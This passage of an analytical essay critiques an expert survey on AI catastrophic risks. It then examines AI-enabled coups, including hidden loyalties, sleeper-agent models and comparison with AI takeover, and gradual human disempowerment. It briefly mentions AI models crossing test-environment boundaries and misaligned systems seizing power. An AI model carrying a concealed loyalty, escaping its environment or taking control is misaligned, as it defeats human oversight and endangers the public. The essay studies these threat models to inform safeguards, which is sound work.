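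Experts consider a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks about 1.2 times as likely as one from power centralization (21% against 18%), but 5.3 times as many documents mention weapons and cyberattacks (112 against 21). If coverage were proportional to these probabilities, and 112 documents still mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, about 96 would mention power centralization.

Sampling error alone probably does not explain the gap. The study's 95% intervals are wide, from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons. But even with the lowest figure for power centralization and the highest for weapons, proportional coverage would mean about 49 documents on power centralization, more than twice the actual number. If the published labels for weapons and fraud were swapped, as the previous section suggested they might have been, the gap is wider.

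The same pattern holds for the five risks that stay above 10% after mitigation. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents and inequality and unemployment in 36, each between 5% and 6% of the total. So three of the five risks that experts expect to remain most dangerous are among the eight that federal documents mention least. AI that pursues its own goals is also in that group, with 38 documents.

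Proportional coverage is only a rough benchmark. The federal count leaves out general laws that restrain concentrations of power, such as antitrust law, election law and constitutional limits on government. The survey also did not cover which measures would work, and legislators may reasonably write more about a risk they know how to reduce. Still, it would be surprising if that justified a 48-to-1 ratio in the number of documents with detailed measures.

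The comparison applies only to US federal documents up to January 2026, not to companies. According to MIT Sloan, the team next plans to examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern.

### Categories wider than the scenarios

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality in its definition of power centralization, which makes the category as broad here as in the federal count. The 18% for power centralization should therefore not be read as the chance of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state.

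The study publishes five expert comments on this risk, and they suggest that many of the experts were thinking about markets. One mentions that ten companies, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Others describe large firms squeezing out start-ups, AI wealth pushing up house prices, and poorer countries falling behind. None describes a coup, and the closest to a political scenario is one in which three AI corporations sell personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

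The scale also creates a problem in the other direction, because it classes the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic. The top level is reserved for global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An expert who followed the scale closely would therefore leave a coup in one country out of the catastrophic figure, unless it looked permanent or caused enough deaths or financial loss to qualify. We cannot tell from this survey whether the chance of a catastrophic coup is closer to 1% or 15%.

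Gradual disempowerment also has no category of its own, but parts of it fall under loss of human agency, the devaluation of human effort, and power centralization.

AI welfare fits the scale worst, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm includes harm to an AI system. Experts had to adapt the human rights column as they saw fit, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned against treating the low score as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

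### Who answered

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Most of the other respondents probably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Among respondents who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, and only five people were from Africa or Latin America. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked for universities, 5% for governments, and 4% for frontier AI companies.

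Specialists in a risk also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below the figures here. However, the tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least around 800 million deaths, while the figures here use a threshold of one million, so most of the difference could come from the definition.

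Exaggeration by the experts would make the percentages wrong, but it would change the ranking only if some experts exaggerated more than others. This is possible because different people rated different risks. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and one group may have been more alarmist than the other. A separate question asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralization came second, with 23.5%. Power centralization's high position therefore does not depend only on the people who specialise in it, although self-selection could still affect both results.

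### How the rounds may have shifted the answers

Delphi studies are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, because they show experts how everyone else answered before the experts answer again. In this study, the researchers showed the experts charts of the group's ratings and the written comments, along with AI-generated summaries. The researchers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saves time but makes it easy to leave a hasty first guess unchanged.

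Some of the changes in scores probably came from real learning. One expert raised several scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' arguments that cutting corners on safety could lead to severe harm. Anonymity also helps, because nobody has to contradict a prominent expert in public. But agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never seen each other's answers.

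The estimates may be rough. One participant noticed that their own moved by about five percentage points between the two policy conditions, and wondered how much of this was just a preference for round numbers. This is a fair worry, because many of the differences between risks are only a few points.

### The five-year horizon

The experts estimated harm up to September 2030. The researchers chose this five-year period because a shorter one might tie estimates too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty. The choice is sensible for a survey, but it gives more weight to dangers that arrive soon.

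A harm can peak after 2030 and still need action before then. One expert predicted that people would neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. Another thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s but not before. Both dangers would score low in an accurate survey, and a government that set its priorities by those scores might act too late.

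The answers also date from autumn 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI models crossed the boundaries of their test environments, so respondents might answer differently today.

### The $100 billion threshold

The definition of catastrophe combines outcomes of very different sizes. Its financial threshold was $10 billion in the pilot, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. "Severe" losses stop at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit neither level, and one expert asked which to choose.

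The same expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion in wages if they were unemployed for one year. That would count as a catastrophe even in a future where most people were much better off. Two other comments use a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. According to these comments, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI scams already exceed that threshold, which would mean some of the catastrophes in the survey are already under way.

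The top level has no upper limit, so it includes human extinction. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking mostly of expensive ransomware or mostly of engineered pandemics. The survey therefore cannot show which risks are most likely to produce the most extreme outcomes, which is its most serious limitation for anyone who prioritizes those outcomes.

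It also weakens the researchers' argument that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, gives nuclear power and aviation as examples. A 10% chance of a million deaths would certainly be intolerable, but societies fairly often accept risks as serious as a 10% chance of $100 billion in losses across the world economy.

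### Surveys that name no mechanism

A much larger survey has drawn sharper criticism. The research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It invited roughly 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 took part, and half of those who answered this question gave a probability of 5% or more.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven objects that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present harms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. Dietterich doubts that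 most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk separately.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She thinks at least one survey should ask about this, though not only this, and that the different concerns together make a case for caution.

This is a good defence of asking the question, since surveys can show how worried a profession is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), for example, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But van Erven's objection still holds for dividing resources, because a 5% chance of extinction by some unspecified route gives a government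 no reason to spend the next million on laboratory security instead of on checks against a coup.

The Delphi study does better, since it separates 24 risks and publishes some of the experts' reasons, but it acknowledges that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different causal pathways. For AI that pursues its own goals, for example, one expert describes models that can work alone on tasks of 40 to 80 hours and mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another imagines an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem. A third expects many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, to cause smaller harms that accumulate. The first scenario calls for better infrastructure security, the second for controls on automated laboratories, and the third for something closer to economic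 regulation, but all three are included in the same average of about 17%.

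## A small group seizing lasting power with AI

In the Delphi study, the experts who commented on power centralization wrote mostly about markets, not AI-enabled coups. The arguments for taking coups seriously are mainly theoretical, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed version.

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. A ruler whose AI systems could do all this work would no longer need to persuade anyone.

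Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government abruptly. In an executive coup, an existing head of state removes checks on their power, such as the courts and legislature, one by one until nothing constrains them. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Those democracies look less secure against executive coups. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

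A military coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore take power if everyone else believes it has already won. But the new rulers still need people's cooperation to govern. In Ghana, one military regime returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. A regime with enough capable AI might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

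The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The systems would have to surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and control robots well enough to replace soldiers. If AI never reaches that level, a coup by robot army is not a serious danger, although weaker systems could still help an elected leader with surveillance and propaganda.

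### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Forethought describes three risk factors, and the most straightforward is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. This could happen without a plot if, for example, a government that feels threatened by a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots might then follow an illegal order years later. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, since the public and other officials would press for AI that follows the law. But it worries that leaders would push for AI loyal to them, that a war or other crisis would reduce scrutiny, and that nobody knows how to write good rules for a constitutional crisis.

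Existing law might not settle the matter either. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but is not confident that its text would forbid an army of robots that obeys only the president.

A hidden loyalty is harder to create but also harder to oppose. The AI system appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers senior executives at AI companies the most likely to create one. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the government and the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought acknowledges that this kind of deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to put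 a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

Davidson gives several reasons why a coup by a company might fail even with much better AI. The company would have to hide the AI's loyalty from its own staff and from outside testers, including testers using methods not yet invented. An automated army would probably consist of hundreds of different systems rather than copies of one model, and controlling all of them might be impossible. An executive might also fear that the AI was secretly disloyal to them. A president faces fewer of these obstacles because they can demand loyal AI in public and call it legitimate. This suggests that heads of state deserve at least as much attention as chief executives, even though companies have easier access to the technology.

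The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs, faster progress by the leader or a government takeover of AI development could reduce the number of leading projects. Executives at each project might also keep full access while employees and the public lose it, especially once AI can replace the human researchers.

In 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, largely because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company restricted access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase. The partners use the model to fix vulnerabilities before others have similar tools. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause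 serious political disruption. The post welcomes Glasswing as a precedent but objects that one private company decides who can defend themselves, with no agreed criteria or democratic accountability.

This fits Forethought's prediction that developers would withhold their most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence that access will narrow to a few people, because several large organisations received the model and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. Restricting the model may have been the safer choice.

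Exclusive access matters more the longer it lasts. The forum post predicts that rivals will catch up quickly, as they have before. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science benchmark, and the same three companies still make the strongest public models in December 2026. With three close competitors, no single company has an overwhelming advantage. But Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI automates AI research, and that the leader could extend it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Past competition cannot settle the question, because no company has yet fully automated AI research.

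The three risk factors also reinforce each other. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A company's openly obedient systems could also help its chief executive create secretly loyal ones.

### Comparison with AI takeover

An AI-enabled coup closely resembles an AI takeover. In both, very capable AI systems overpower everyone else, but in a coup they do so on behalf of a small group of people.

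| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains power | Misaligned AI systems | A person or small group |
| What goes wrong first | Developers fail to give the systems the intended goals | Too few people control what the systems do |
| Effect of solving alignment | Removes the main cause | Could make a coup easier, since a leader could trust the systems |
| Why anyone would attempt it | The systems' goals conflict with human control | Some people already want more power |
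| Safeguards that help | Audits for hidden goals, strong security, monitoring of how AI is used | The same, plus limits on what leaders can order |

In the interview with AXRP, Davidson ranked coups second to AI takeover in importance, but first after accounting for neglect. Davidson also ranked them above biological attacks by terrorists, reasoning that few people want to kill everyone and that doing so with a pathogen is hard, whereas many people want power and could keep it for a long time. Davidson said this comparison was not based on deep thought.

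There is good evidence that, as of early 2026, law neglects this risk. US federal documents and the European and Californian rules for developers all cover concentrated power even less than loss of control. Neglect in research is less certain, because published risk lists include power centralization nearly as often as AI that pursues its own goals, though many of the power centralization entries may be about monopolies.

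The claim about importance is harder to support. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, similar to the chance of AI takeover, but called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a coup requires perhaps two doubtful steps, such as a leader deciding to attempt it and the plan working. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly 10%. Davidson wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a head of state. These estimates are too rough to show that the two risks are equally likely, but they give no good reason to ignore either.

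Importance also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a coup would destroy a tenth of it. If both were equally likely, preventing the takeover would be worth ten times as much, so work on coups would have to be at least ten times as productive to deserve priority. On these assumptions, a coup that ended the race to build AI and so prevented a takeover would be the lesser evil if the chance of takeover was otherwise above 10%.

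But a coup probably would not prevent an AI takeover. A leader who staged one would have to give AI systems control over weapons while most people who might supervise those systems opposed the plan. As Davidson points out, if the systems only appeared to be aligned, the leader would be making it easier for them to seize power. The race with other countries might also continue. And the assumption that human rule would preserve nine-tenths of the future's value has little support, especially if the ruler were cruel and the rule were permanent.

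### How seized power could become permanent

Past dictatorships have ended, so a coup needs some further mechanism to become an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and call the hard, consequential decisions that would follow "grand challenges". These include AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentrated power, the lock-in of values, digital minds, the governance of space, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the risk of wasting the benefits, and "unknown unknowns".

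MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of rapid progress on two trends. The computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the efficiency of running a model at a given level of ability was improving about 10 times a year. Together these could increase the number of AI researchers 2.5 × 10 = 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort would produce a century of progress in a decade, even after allowing for slow experiments. Their lowest projection for the ten years after AI matches human research effort is a ten-billion-fold increase. This extrapolates trends from early 2025 a long way, but the projection could be a million times too high and still reach the 10,000-fold increase.

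Speed matters because human decisions would not accelerate as much as technology. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

Accelerating growth could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path a year apart. The leader stays ahead by the same ratio if both grow at a constant percentage rate, but the ratio widens every year if the growth rate keeps rising. The leader could use its temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals, patents and sites for power stations, or to shape regulation in its favour.

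Lock-in requires a regime to survive the things that usually end regimes, such as disloyal supporters, popular revolt, succession and foreign rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest how AI could weaken each of these threats:

- Automated soldiers and officials would not need to be won over or kept loyal.
- Surveillance, perhaps with accurate lie detection, could identify dissidents early.
- AI systems could preserve a ruler's values as exactly as a text preserves a constitution, so the regime could outlast the ruler.
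- A country far ahead of the rest could become a world government, with no outside competitor to defeat it.

Some of these technologies could also protect people. Surveillance might expose a coup plot, and AI that enforces treaties could help rival countries keep a promise to share power. The argument that a regime could last permanently is weaker than the argument that a coup could succeed. AI could remove the familiar causes of a regime's collapse, but a regime that depended entirely on AI could have new weaknesses, including misalignment.

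Competition for resources in space could make an early advantage even harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it with the growth of Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. Industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth, so a country or company that got there first could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. Other star systems might be claimed later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these would be easier to defend than to capture, in which case the first division of them could last indefinitely.

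All this is much more speculative than a coup in one country, but some of the relevant decisions may come soon. In March 2025 the authors expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They suggest rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's economy. They also suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System, an issue that got little attention in space law at the time. Agreeing to such rules now would impose little burden if the space economy stayed small.

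### Problems that later AI may not solve

One might object that only alignment needs attention today, because a misaligned superintelligent AI will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, including nanotechnology and technologies that reshape human preferences. They expect these technologies to arrive late and see limited value in preparing for them now.

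The objection fails for coups, however, because the small group that had seized power would control the superintelligent AI and have no reason to ask it how to give that power back. The authors also expect this danger to arrive earlier than AI takeover, since AI could more easily help people who already have some power than seize power with no human help.

Other opportunities disappear even if the danger comes later. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives in office when the most powerful AI arrives may have been chosen years before. Agreements to share power are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. The average is the same, but the first fifth is worth much more to them than the last. Once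 one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible. This is a serious problem because the winner would be the party most able to break the promise.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Forethought proposes rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce them, and wider sharing of information and authority. The table lists the main proposals and their drawbacks. Forethought names some of these drawbacks, and the others follow from how the measures would work.

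| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Obedience to a leader's illegal orders | The law can be unclear, and cautious systems may refuse legitimate work |
| Divide command of military AI among several people | One person ordering a coup | Probably slower decisions in wartime |
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One developer's hidden loyalty spreading through the army | The army may have to use some less capable systems |
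| Give independent auditors access to models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | Exposes trade secrets, and auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |
| Apply security rules to senior executives too | Secret changes by insiders | Slower research and possible legal risk |
| Publish capabilities and how computing power is used | Leaders concealing how strong their AI is | Can reveal information that helps adversaries |
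| Avoid a single national AI project | Exclusive access and a single point of failure | Gives up a possible way to reduce racing and improve security |

Sharing powerful AI more widely would also reduce exclusive access, but it could put dangerous capabilities in the hands of terrorists.

A rule that AI should follow the law leaves open who interprets the law. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people gain enormous power. If the systems defer to a committee or court, its members could stage a coup themselves. If they rely on their own reading of the text, a leader might find a loophole. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test the systems on a huge number of unusual cases in advance, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

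Strict obedience to the law could also prevent change that later generations would welcome. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, noted that American independence was illegal under British law. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Today, nobody knows in advance whom soldiers would support in a constitutional crisis, but an automated army's allegiance would already be set, whether or not anyone had chosen it deliberately.

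A single national project may involve the hardest trade-off. It might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety and make models harder for foreign spies to steal, both of which could lower the risk of AI takeover. But it would remove the rival developers who could audit each other's systems. Davidson thinks that a well-designed central project could still be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained companies or the president, but that several regulated projects would be safer still. With two independent developers, for example, one company's AI could operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

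A determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government could not unilaterally rewrite its contracts with AI companies, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. It also expects many potential coup leaders to be opportunists who would act only if seizing power were easy. That seems plausible for executives who never set out to rule a country, but less so for a head of state who has spent years weakening the courts.

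Warnings about coups could help someone seize power. A president could cite the danger of a company coup to install political allies at every AI developer, or to bring all AI development under presidential control. MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to empower "responsible" decision-makers is especially easy to abuse, because most leaders consider themselves responsible and their opponents dangerous. Forethought hopes that uncertainty about who will be in a position to seize power gives everyone a reason to support limits, but a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company may already think their chances are good. Safeguards that let rival parties, courts and companies block each other are therefore safer than those that depend on picking trustworthy people, even if they slow decisions.

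## Humans losing influence gradually, without a takeover

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to want power. People could give up their influence over the economy, culture and government themselves, one sensible decision at a time, as AI becomes cheaper and better than they are. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss could become permanent even if AI improves steadily and no AI system tries to seize control.

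### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

The argument starts from two reasons institutions serve people. People have explicit controls over them, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people: companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that stopped its members from feeding themselves would die out with them. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, so it is easy to overlook.

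David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, applied the idea to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies, so competition between countries favoured democracy. Other causes surely mattered too, but the argument only requires that being useful helped ordinary people get and keep their rights.

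AI would remove the dependence on human workers. An employer who keeps human staff out of loyalty will lose customers to one who uses cheaper AI. Economists often reply that, because of comparative advantage, people could still earn something even if AI were better at every job, by doing the jobs where their disadvantage is smallest. Duvenaud answers that people might be so slow and unreliable by comparison that involving them would cost more than their work was worth. Investors would then have little reason to fund universities, and people would fall further behind AI.

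AI could also make institutions better at pursuing goals that only partly match what people want. A video company that maximises viewing time already serves its users imperfectly, and more capable AI would help it keep them watching even longer.

Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. Suppose AI companies come to earn most of a country's income. They can pay for more lobbying and produce most of its news and entertainment, and people influenced by this material may decide that AI should run more of the government. New laws could then let companies automate faster. But the same links could protect people, since voters with secure incomes could elect governments that restrain the companies. The argument therefore depends on an initial loss large enough to make these links reduce people's influence instead of protecting it. The most obvious candidate is the loss of paid work.

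### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose most of their influence and still become richer. Suppose the world economy produces 100 units and people decide how to use 90 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units and people decide how to use 500. Their share has fallen from 90% to 5%, but they control more than five times as much. This is relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people end up with less than they had, perhaps too little to live on.

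Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, because almost everything would become cheaper. The danger comes later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. An acre that supports one family might instead support millions of digital minds, and many people might come to see the family's use of it as selfish. To keep the land, the family would have to rely on property rights it could no longer defend.

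Relative disempowerment is not obviously bad. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might run things more the way people want. This seems right if people can take back control when they dislike the results. Otherwise, their future depends entirely on the AI staying aligned.

### A state that no longer needs wages

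This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect on government. A country collects $200 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. AI then replaces most workers and makes the economy much larger, so the government collects $400 billion, nearly all of it from taxes on AI systems and other capital.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from wages | $160 billion | $10 billion |
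| Revenue from AI and other capital | $40 billion | $390 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of the wage tax base strikes or emigrates | $16 billion (8% of revenue) | $1 billion (0.25%) |
| Loss if a tenth of the capital moves abroad | $4 billion (2%) | $39 billion (9.75%) |
| Annual gain from schooling that raises wages by 10% | $16 billion | $1 billion |

At first, angry workers can cost the government four times as much as angry owners of capital. Afterwards, the owners can cost it 39 times as much as the workers. If schooling costs $5 billion a year, it more than pays for itself at first, but afterwards it loses $4 billion a year. The government could easily afford this, since its revenue has doubled, but it would need a reason other than money to want educated citizens.

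Elections also give a government reason to heed voters, and the table leaves them out. A government that closed the schools could still lose office. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one while earning a large income from it, though most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. The table shows only that one of several reasons to heed voters would nearly disappear.

Duvenaud thinks the electoral reason would weaken too. If most people lived on a basic income from the state, politics could become a fight over how to divide it, and perhaps 30% or 40% of the population would have time to protest every day. Governments now tolerate some disruption partly because they need people to move around freely and go to work. Without that need, they might restrict protest, and those that did might outcompete the rest. Duvenaud concedes that the fight need not be zero-sum, because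 citizens could campaign together for a larger total.

### Harms that accumulate

The society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might run very efficiently while ignoring what people want. In a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society stops working. As *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises it, AI causes many comparatively mild harms that weaken political and economic systems until they can no longer absorb shocks. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. A financial crisis that a healthy society would survive could bring down one where people no longer trusted the banks, the news or the government.

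Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes a looser version in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). In this scenario, which he calls a "hot mess", AI turns out very badly but nobody can point to a single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In Barak's example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public hostility slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, and inequality grows. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does limited damage. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, leaving the best ones to national security agencies and the companies' own researchers. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme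 of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first.

In this scenario, the causes build up slowly, but the disaster itself is a sudden war. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a reasonable safety measure, but here it contributes to the war by increasing secrecy and making each country more afraid of the other.

Barak is optimistic overall, but guesses that if the transition to AGI goes badly, a hot mess will be the reason. This guess is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he defines the category as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it includes every outcome that the named scenarios leave out. The "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey of researchers may have received the largest share for the same reason. Planners can prepare for a category this wide only by investing in things that help in many situations.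 Barak suggests spreading AI's economic benefits widely, because a society in which most people suffer while a few gain is more likely to become unstable.

### Why policy tends to miss slow losses

Governments usually act after something has happened, but a gradual loss of influence has no date or victim, unlike a cyberattack. Planning libraries also favour dangers with a clear trigger, for reasons a later section explains. Barak compares the quick response to COVID-19 with the sluggish response to climate change, and worries that AI risk may look more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not."

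It is also hard to say who is responsible. If a thousand companies each replace a tenth of their staff, workers as a group may lose much of their bargaining power, but no single company will have caused it. Regulators and courts would have no particular company to fine or hold liable.

Each step in a gradual loss of human influence can be a good decision. A benefits office might start by using AI to draft decisions that officials check. The AI makes fewer mistakes than the officials do, so they start checking only one case in twenty. The office then stops replacing staff who retire, and uses AI to sort appeals too. Ten years later, nobody there can decide a difficult case without it. An auditor who reviewed any one of these changes would probably have approved it, since each saved money and may have helped claimants.

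Similar steps could matter far more in an army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of human control may be too subtle to notice until people have already ceded authority.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that policy myopia itself causes disempowerment. Myopia is usually described only as a mistake about attention, in which officials deal with visible problems and neglect more serious ones. According to the paper, once AI systems help to allocate resources, institutions see human deliberation as a delay and remove it to save time. Better priority lists would not help if nobody had the time or authority to act on them. This is plausible for offices that compete on speed, but constitutional courts are slow on purpose, and governments have not automated them to make them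 faster.

The devaluation of human effort, one part of gradual disempowerment, was among the risks that US federal documents covered least as of January 2026. Researchers now study gradual disempowerment more than they used to, and several of the papers in this section appeared in 2026.

### The objection that people would fight back

Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse and never slows the decline, and that the scenarios extend technical and economic trends while assuming that people's attitudes stay as they are.

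Jedlička instead describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about a technology. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause.
- Beliefs can lead to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.
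- Early choices can be hard to reverse. An Act of Parliament in 1846 settled which railway gauge Britain would use, and choices about releasing or training AI models might last just as long.
- Countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so a "global and permanent" loss of influence is less likely than the scenarios assume.
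- People may bond with AI or rebel against it. In one experiment, children bonded with robots within days and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. But people who feel that something threatens their freedom often fight to restore it.

These reactions could begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting AI to surpass them. If the reaction were strong enough, it could stop the development that people feared, making their prediction false.

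This is a serious criticism, because large technological changes have rarely gone unopposed. But Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write equally good scripts, a strike would cost the studios very little, and Kulveit and colleagues predict this loss of leverage. The textile workers, whom employers could partly replace, lost. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while the economy still needs the people who resist. If Jedlička is right that anticipation matters, early resistance is more likely, but it may still not come early enough.

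A contested future would not necessarily be safer. Jedlička sees possible conflict between groups that depend on the AI industry and groups that have lost their livelihoods to it, and accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Disempowerment could also proceed for years, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before a sudden uprising interrupts it. Jedlička does not estimate how likely any of these paths is. The critique's main lesson for planners is that a scenario should include the public's response, which could prevent a disaster or cause a different one.

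### Can democracies redistribute and correct course?

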